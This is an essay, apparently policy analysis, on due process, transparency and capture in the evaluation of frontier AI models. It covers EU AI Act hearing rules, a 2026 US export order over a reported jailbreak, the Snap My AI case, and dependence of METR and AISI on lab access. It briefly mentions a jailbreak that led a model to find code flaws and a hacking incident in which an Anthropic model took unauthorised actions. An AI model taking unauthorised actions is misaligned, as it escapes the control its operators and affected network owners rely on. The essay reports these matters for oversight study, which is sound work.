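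The publisher needs the final say in practice as well as formally. The CPSC makes the formal decision about a warning, but it may weaken the wording to avoid a lawsuit. AISI has a different reason to compromise, since it may need access to Northlight's next model. A rule requiring the evaluator to publish the developer's objections unchanged gives it an alternative to negotiating over each sentence.

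An emergency exception is more useful if the agreement defines when it applies. The CPSC had similar emergency powers in both cases, but it used them about a month after learning of the child's death on a Tread+ and almost 14 months after staff had counted 17 deaths in the Rock 'n Play. An evaluator could agree to shorten the review to 24 hours if attackers are already using a flaw, the finding has leaked or the model has harmed someone. Northlight would still have time to point out that the evaluator had named the wrong model, and the warning could omit the details of the attack.

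## The right to be heard when a finding has legal force

A critical audit or safety warning harms a company mainly through publicity, so the company can respond by trying to persuade its customers that the critic is wrong. Persuading customers doesn't help if the government can use the finding to fine the company or to recall or ban its product. The company then has to comply even if the finding is mistaken, so it has a stronger claim to a hearing first.

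The grader wrongly passed Tern on four tasks. In a research report, correcting its score from 31 to 27 makes a small difference to what readers think of it. But if the law banned any model that completed at least 30 of 50 cyber-attack tasks, Northlight could sell Tern only if the score was corrected.

A hearing before a penalty has to cover whether the penalty is needed as well as whether the finding is accurate. Northlight might accept that Tern is dangerous but argue that blocking one kind of request would remove the danger without a ban. If Northlight later goes to court, the judges will need written reasons to review.

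CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with labs, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A result that began as advice to the developer could therefore become the basis for an order against it. An access agreement should say whether the evaluator may pass its findings to enforcement officials, and what hearing the developer would then get.

### The EU's hearing rules

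The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Before the AI Office evaluates one under Article 92, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission explains that the office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access to the model. This dialogue could settle some questions early.

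The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission can demand a model's weights and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, a protection that AISI has to negotiate for. If the Commission appoints outside experts to run the evaluation, the developer can object that they are not independent.

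The developer's right to a hearing comes from Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. It borrows Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which the EU already applied to ordinary products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before making the decision. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company "as soon as possible" and promptly review the decision, with no deadline in days for either step.

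The 10-day period would apply if, for example, the Commission used its power under Article 93 to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

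These rights apply to decisions, so it is less clear what Northlight could claim if the AI Office only published a critical evaluation of Tern. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before any individual measure that would affect them adversely. Northlight could argue that official criticism is such a measure, but a court might disagree.

### Seeing the evidence

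A company can't answer a finding properly without seeing the evidence behind it. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for access to the file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file. They see it without redactions but may not pass on what they read.

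This arrangement protects rival companies that have given evidence, but it could weaken the check on facts. The engineers who know Tern best work for Northlight, so they could not read the unredacted file. The developer also cannot see the Commission's internal documents, and the rules do not specify whether those include transcripts of the Commission's tests. If the Commission had also made Northlight switch off its logs, Northlight might have no record of the four disputed tasks. The Commission could avoid this by citing the transcripts in its preliminary findings, which would entitle Northlight to see them.

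Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and national security interests. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and describe what it wants removed. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then set a disclosure date at least another week later. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest" in doing so.

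This is a right to request redactions, and the regulator makes the final decision. Northlight might argue that a bad score is confidential, since the regulation does not define "other confidential information", but it would have to persuade the Commission.

The regulation does not require the Commission to publish its decisions, but it lets the Commission ask companies to identify secrets in a decision, so its drafters evidently expected some publication. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does require the Commission to publish its main decisions, including any penalties. Under the AI Act, the Commission could in principle fine Northlight and tell the public very little. That would be unusual, because the Commission routinely announces even preliminary findings in competition and online-platform cases, but a customer can't insist on publication.

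These rules have had little use so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models also got questions about their additional duties. By early December there appeared to be no public case of a compulsory evaluation or a fine, so nobody knows how long a contested case would take.

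### The American order of June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

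Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials have often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China and do not make them public. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

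Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

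The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

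If Sacks is right, Anthropic had some warning and a chance to argue. But an informal request sets no deadline for a response and leaves no written finding to correct. Officials and Anthropic could also have easily tested the central dispute, probably within a few days, by trying the same task on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and comparing the results.

It is also unclear who assessed the danger. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. If CAISI did assess the jailbreak, a government evaluator's finding helped to shut down two products, and as far as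 is known, the developer did not receive that finding in writing.

### How Anthropic could contest the order

Anthropic could have applied for licences, negotiated or sued. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to cooperate, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

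On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. So an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or officials had decided the flaw had never been serious.

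The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June and said the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court less reason to decide whether the order had been lawful.

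Legal analysts disagree about the strength of the government's case. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework, because a model's weights are a form of technology and some of its answers might be too. But he called the letter "standardless". Other analysts focused on three problems:

- *Using a model may not be an export.* A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export.
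- *The rule was narrower than the order.* Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it feared, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.
- *Congress was already considering a new power.* In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

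Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology, because foreign rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But even a real danger does not excuse the lack of a written finding, because officials could have described the danger to Anthropic in confidence.

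A separate case shows that a lawsuit can bring out the government's evidence. Earlier in 2026 the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred federal agencies from using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government submitted the administrative record to justify its actions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the case was still going on in mid-June, more than three months after the designation. Few companies could leave their best products switched off that long while waiting to see the evidence.

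The table compares the American order with the two procedures in the EU.

| | EU fine | Urgent EU measure | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Preliminary findings, then a decision with exact grounds | A decision with exact grounds | Legal provisions, but no details of the concern, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing beforehand | At least 21 days | Not if the urgency makes it impossible | No formal hearing |
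| Hearing afterwards | Appeal to the Court of Justice | As soon as possible, with a prompt review | Negotiation, with no set procedure |
| Evidence shown | Documents mentioned in the findings, and limited access to the rest of the file | No access to the file at first | A verbal account, according to Anthropic |

In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block a model under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some members of Congress had similar concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In response to calls for more rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

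### The provisional finding against Snap

Commerce kept its reasons private throughout. In 2023, by contrast, a British regulator publicised a finding before the company concerned had answered it.

In February 2023 Snap gave paying British subscribers to its messaging app, Snapchat, a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology. It extended the chatbot to all British users in April. On 6 October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced that it had sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. The commissioner, John Edwards, said the provisional findings suggested a "worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users before launch. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until it had done a proper assessment.

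The ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law, and said it would consider Snap's response before making a final decision. Snap replied publicly that My AI had gone through a robust legal and privacy review. It kept the chatbot running and revised its risk assessment. On 21 May 2024, 228 days after the announcement, the ICO closed the case without an enforcement notice, satisfied that Snap's assessment now complied with the law.

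Snap spent more than seven months under a public accusation, and the case ended without a penalty. Many people who saw the headlines in October probably never heard the outcome. But the ICO did not withdraw its original criticism. An enforcement notice is meant to change what a company does next, so Snap could remove the need for one by improving its assessment, even if the first version had been inadequate.

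The public gained an early warning about a product that many teenagers were already using. Other companies learned that the ICO expected them to assess a chatbot's risks thoroughly before launching it, and the ICO called the case a warning shot for the industry. The publicity is harder to credit for Snap's improvements, because a private notice would have carried the same legal threat.

Early publication was easier to justify here than it would be for many AI findings. Parents could act on the warning by keeping their children off the chatbot, and the announcement did not help anyone misuse it. A provisional finding that Tern can attack hospital networks might attract attackers and alarm hospitals that could do little about it. If an evaluator does publish a provisional finding, it should give a date for the final decision. The ICO gave a clear caveat, but a reader in October could not have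 known that the final decision would take until May.

### When a company uses its rights to stall

A developer with a large legal team could try to use the EU's procedure to delay a decision. Northlight could challenge the experts' independence, ask for more time, request further documents and claim that dozens of passages are secret. A rejected secrecy claim takes at least two weeks to resolve if Northlight objects. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026. A leading lab can probably hire more lawyers than that for one case.

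The minimum of 21 days to answer preliminary findings would take up 17 percent of Tern's 122 days on sale, and the Commission would first need weeks or months to test the model and write the findings. A determined company could easily prolong the case until its model was obsolete.

The EU's rules limit this. The Commission can ignore a late response, refuse an extension that would harm the investigation, and treat an unsupported secrecy claim as invalid. Northlight also could not easily outlast the case, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine. That period starts again whenever the Commission takes a formal step, such as requesting information, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

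A fine two years later would not protect people using Tern now, though it might deter the next developer. To protect them, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market. It can do this only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the AI Act. The developer is heard afterwards, under the urgency exception in Article 18.

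Acting first makes sense when waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistaken suspension. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the finding is right. If it is, each day of waiting does harm *h*, after subtracting the benefits of keeping the model on sale. If it is wrong, each day of suspension costs *c*. The regulator should suspend the model before the hearing if:

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

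If the finding has a 30 percent chance of being right, the daily harm would have to be more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the daily loss from a mistaken suspension to justify suspending immediately. At 90 percent, it would have to be more than only about a ninth of that loss. An uncertain finding can therefore justify an immediate suspension if the danger is grave enough, but a modest danger calls for stronger evidence. The length of the hearing does not affect which choice is better, but a shorter hearing reduces the damage from a wrong decision, whichever way the regulator decides.

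The American order of June 2026 was an urgent measure that did not provide for a hearing. Officials may have had good reason to act that Friday, but Anthropic then spent 18 days negotiating with no deadline for confirming or withdrawing the finding. The EU promises a prompt review, but its rules do not limit how long an interim measure can last.

An expiry date on a suspension order would give the regulator a reason to act quickly. In Tern's case, the Commission could suspend only the model's cyber functions, send Northlight the transcripts the same day and hear its answer within five working days. The order would lapse after 21 days unless the Commission confirmed it in a written decision. Northlight would gain nothing by stalling, because Tern's cyber functions would stay suspended while it argued its case.

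## How dependence on labs for access affects what is published

A developer can influence a report without a veto if the evaluator is worried about getting the next model. Even if Northlight accepted every word about Tern, the evaluator's staff could still wonder whether a blunter report would lose them early access to Tern's successor. This is a form of *capture*, in which an overseer drifts toward the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without a bribe, a threat or even a conversation.

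*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on researcher Meredith Whittaker's earlier account of "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that is free to reach and publish its own conclusions, and is also able to run and repeat its tests and keep working over time. By that definition, AISI could have full control over its reports and still not be fully independent, because it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it.

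### Four routes to a softer report

A developer can influence what is published most directly by withdrawing access. It can refuse to supply its next model, or supply it late, for fewer days or without the "helpful only" version. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a rushed launch, so the evaluator may never know whether it is being punished. AISI and CAISI are both vulnerable because their agreements with labs are voluntary.

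*Shared staff and careers* affect what is published more slowly. Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of the best jobs for them are at the labs. AISI pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so some of its testers will presumably consider moving to a lab. A tester who hopes to work at Northlight next year has a personal reason not to embarrass it. Friendship matters too, since it is harder to call people reckless when you know them well. But former lab staff know where to look for problems, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would probably run worse tests.

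Funding and free computing create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither needs a lab's money to pay its staff. Private evaluators are more exposed. METR takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, but says companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can take them back.

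*Self-censorship* requires nothing from the developer at all. The evaluator guesses what would annoy the company and leaves it out.

Even a conscientious evaluator might withhold useful information to protect access, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator values a year's access to Northlight's models at 100 points of public benefit, and believes that one blunt sentence would raise the chance of losing that access by one percentage point. The expected loss from including the sentence is then 1 point. If the sentence would give readers only 0.8 points of benefit, leaving it out seems responsible. After ten such decisions, the public has lost 8 points of information to protect what the evaluator thinks are 10 points of access.

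But the evaluator may have overestimated the danger. If each sentence really raised the risk by 0.2 percentage points, omitting all ten reduced it by only 2 points. The evaluator would have trouble discovering this mistake, because Northlight would probably have kept supplying models either way. Under either estimate, the evaluator would keep a sentence it considered worth a 20-point risk. This kind of caution therefore tends to remove awkward details and comparisons but leave the main conclusions in place.

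### What METR says it left out

METR has described this pressure more openly than any other evaluator. In notes to its Frontier Risk Report, METR said its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller judgements. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions, but says the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

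Leaving out a weak and peripheral claim is often good editing, but it becomes bias if the evaluator keeps equally weak claims that are flattering. METR does not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. The decision about comparisons probably harmed readers more. A hospital choosing between two suppliers, or a legislator who wants to know which lab is the most careless, needs the comparison that the companies would find most uncomfortable.

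There is good evidence that METR is willing to criticize the labs. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and said it did not think the company's report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR's November finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold is another example.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their text or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions.

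This makes it hard to believe that METR suppresses its most important findings about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against milder softening, because in the invented example important findings survive and smaller ones disappear. Only METR's staff could list any claims they dropped.

### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No". Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes four arguments:

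- *Social ties.* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.
- *Size.* METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
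- *Money.* METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens that can be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- *Authority.* Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

The argument about donors is the weakest. Gyges concedes there is no proof that the money given to RAND was meant for METR at the time, and a donor who worries about AI risk might want METR to be harsh. The tokens matter more, but mainly because METR needs them to run large tests. Even an evaluator that could never resell the tokens would be worse off if the supply stopped.

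METR's small staff limits how much of a company it can examine, though a few people with good access can still find serious problems. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic has given up any veto over the embedded METR team's reports, which protects the current report, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next one.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But anyone who tests unreleased models, including METR, depends on the developer operationally to some extent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem with the whole field, since labs largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public sees. It warns that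 a system that relies on the goodwill of a few companies is open to capture.

Gyges's comparison with bank regulators also raises a question about AISI. Most of the objections about donors and tokens don't apply to AISI because it is part of a government, but it has no more power than METR to insist on seeing an unreleased model. It experienced the consequences of this in September 2026.

### AISI's lost access in September 2026

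Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners as quickly as possible (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

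British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test these models either. Two days later Politico reported the apparent reason: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

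A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

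Access returned in October. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Accounts of the interruption usually give its length as 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for 23 days when Politico's report appeared.

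No source shows that AISI's report on the July hacking incident caused Anthropic to withhold anything, although the report appeared four weeks before Mythos 5.1 and attributed most of the unauthorised actions to an Anthropic model. The White House request is a simpler explanation, especially since it also covered OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had described the administration in July as already dictating who could use new models from both companies.

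If the policy applied to every new frontier model, it is unclear why AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before release in the same month. eWeek points out that AISI had also tested Mythos 5 when only selected US organisations could use it. US agencies may have finished their own reviews of those two models first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

AISI's staff published a damaging report and lost access to that company's next model within a month. This could make AISI more cautious even if the findings had nothing to do with the loss of access, because testers wording the next report might remember the timing better than the explanation.

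So far there is little sign of such caution. On 23 October, less than two weeks after regaining access, AISI published its long and unflattering study of Mythos 5. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests on a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. The cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models were switched off for these tests, so AISI evidently had more than ordinary customer access.

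### Evidence from medical trials

AI evaluation is too new for anyone to have measured how much dependence on labs changes what evaluators publish. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. University doctors run many drug trials for the companies that make the drugs, and a doctor who upsets a sponsor may not be invited to run its next trial.

In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues published a study of 44 company-initiated trials in the medical journal JAMA. They read the detailed plans, or protocols, that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved for the trials in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the 44 protocols restricted the researchers' publication rights, and half gave the company ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned the restrictions.

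The sample was small and came from one city. It included only published trials, so it missed any that a company had blocked completely.

Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues published a much larger study in PLOS Medicine in 2016. They examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those (86 percent) gave the company a right to review or reject manuscripts.

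That percentage is hard to interpret because it combines previews with vetoes, but the finding about disclosure is clearer. Kasenda and colleagues could read 432 of the agreements, and 268 of the trials they covered led to a publication. In 197 of those 268 (74 percent), the article did not mention the agreement. About a quarter of the articles that did mention it described it in a way that was inconsistent with the protocol.

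Neither study shows how often companies used their rights. A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine gives some idea of how much can be left out of published research. Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received the results of all 74 trials because companies needed its approval to sell the drugs.

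| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but according to the FDA, 51 percent had. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies, authors or journal editors were responsible, so the gap does not measure the effect of restrictive contracts. But it shows how far a published record can mislead even if many individual articles are accurate.

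### Whether medicine's reforms worked

In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The announcement seems to have had little effect on protocols at first. Gøtzsche and colleagues looked at 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar restrictions.

The next reform made it harder to hide a trial's existence. From 2005, the same journals required researchers to enter each trial in a public register before recruiting patients. A 2007 US law also required many sponsors to post their results, usually within a year of finishing the trial.

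Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of 4,209 trials covered by the law, and had done so on time for 41 percent. Companies did better than universities. The government could fine sponsors who broke the law but had not yet done so.

Still, the reporting of negative trials shows signs of improvement. Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study in 2022 with four newer drugs. Seven of 15 negative trials had appeared in journals as negative, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. The sample is small and comes from one branch of medicine, and because several reforms happened at once, it's hard to say which one helped.

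The lesson for AI is that promises of editorial freedom did less than records outsiders could check. People could use the register to ask what had happened to a missing trial, and Turner and colleagues could use the FDA's files to see what the journals had left out. No comparable public record exists of the tests AISI and CAISI have begun, so outsiders could not carry out a similar study of them.

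### Safeguards against capture

A law requiring developers to give access would weaken their main source of influence. The EU AI Office can already require access, but AISI would need legislation to do so. But a British law might not have prevented the trouble in September, because the White House could have made the same request. An American lab would then have had to choose between defying its own government and delaying its launch in Britain.

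Some American states have started to legislate, but their laws vary in strength. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's law lets the state approve independent evaluators from 2028 but doesn't require developers to use one. Even a compulsory audit may favor the developer if the developer can pick the auditor.

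Having several evaluators makes it less likely that a problem will go unpublished because one institution is cautious. If three evaluators each had an independent 50 percent chance of leaving out a particular finding, the chance that all three would do so would be 12.5 percent. But all three may fear losing access to the same company, in which case their decisions aren't independent. Being able to choose among evaluators can also help the developer. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary that METR (2026) drafted. So Mythos 5.1 was released with an outside evaluation even though AISI had not seen the model.

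It would be better if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests how much this could matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

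Financial auditors commonly rotate staff. In the US, the lead partner on a public company's audit has to step down after five years. An AI evaluator would have to move people much sooner to make any difference, and would lose some of their knowledge of a lab's systems each time. It would be less disruptive to keep the technical staff in place but give final approval of each report to someone who doesn't negotiate with that lab. The evaluator could also make senior staff wait several months before joining a company they had tested, though AISI might have to pay more to attract people on those terms.

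Published contracts show readers what a developer could have changed. They also make unusual terms easier to criticise and let new evaluators see what terms others have obtained, though they don't make evaluators more willing to stand up to developers. Experience in medicine suggests that the contract itself should be published before the test begins. Relying on the people who write the reports to disclose the agreement did not work there, since most of the articles Kasenda and colleagues examined did not mention it.

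*Public notice when a company withdraws* raises the cost of using access as a threat. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 mainly from the Financial Times, which is not something an evaluator can rely on. AISI could instead publish a short entry for each leading model on the day of its release:

> Tern: supplied on 4 April, with and without safeguards. Tern 2: not supplied. Northlight says a government asked it to wait.

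Notice of a refusal should be automatic. If AISI had to decide each time whether to reveal a refusal, the decision would become a way to please or annoy the company. Including the company's explanation would also be fairer to companies that had no choice but to refuse.

None of these would reveal a claim that an evaluator quietly dropped. To record such omissions, the evaluator could keep a private log of every finding it removed from a draft, flattering or unflattering, with the reason. A parliamentary committee or public auditor could read the log in confidence once a year and check whether the evaluator had applied the same standard to both kinds of finding. The log would depend on staff recording their omissions honestly, and it would miss anything they never wrote down. But it would help a tester argue for keeping an awkward sentence, because deleting it would require an explanation.

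## Findings that governments keep back

A government can order its own AI evaluator not to publish findings, even if the evaluator never softens them to please a lab. American officials reportedly gave CAISI such an order in June 2026. They have also kept secret the framework under which federal agencies test the most capable models.

### How CAISI's public reports stopped

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few, such as those of China's DeepSeek models. It was not obliged to publish more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

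The centre was unstable before the reports stopped. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The agencies would share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order did not mention sharing them with the public.

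A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. CAISI would keep testing models for the government. The instruction came amid fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

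Officials do not seem to have confirmed it since, but the reports did stop. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre was no longer publishing its research, and that appears not to have changed. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Two former officials, also unnamed, said the White House had recently asked for the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

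The public still sees some of CAISI's work, such as its guidance on test methods and AISI's summary of their joint tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If the government allowed reports on foreign models but not on American ones, readers would get a lopsided picture of which models are dangerous.

### The framework nobody outside can read

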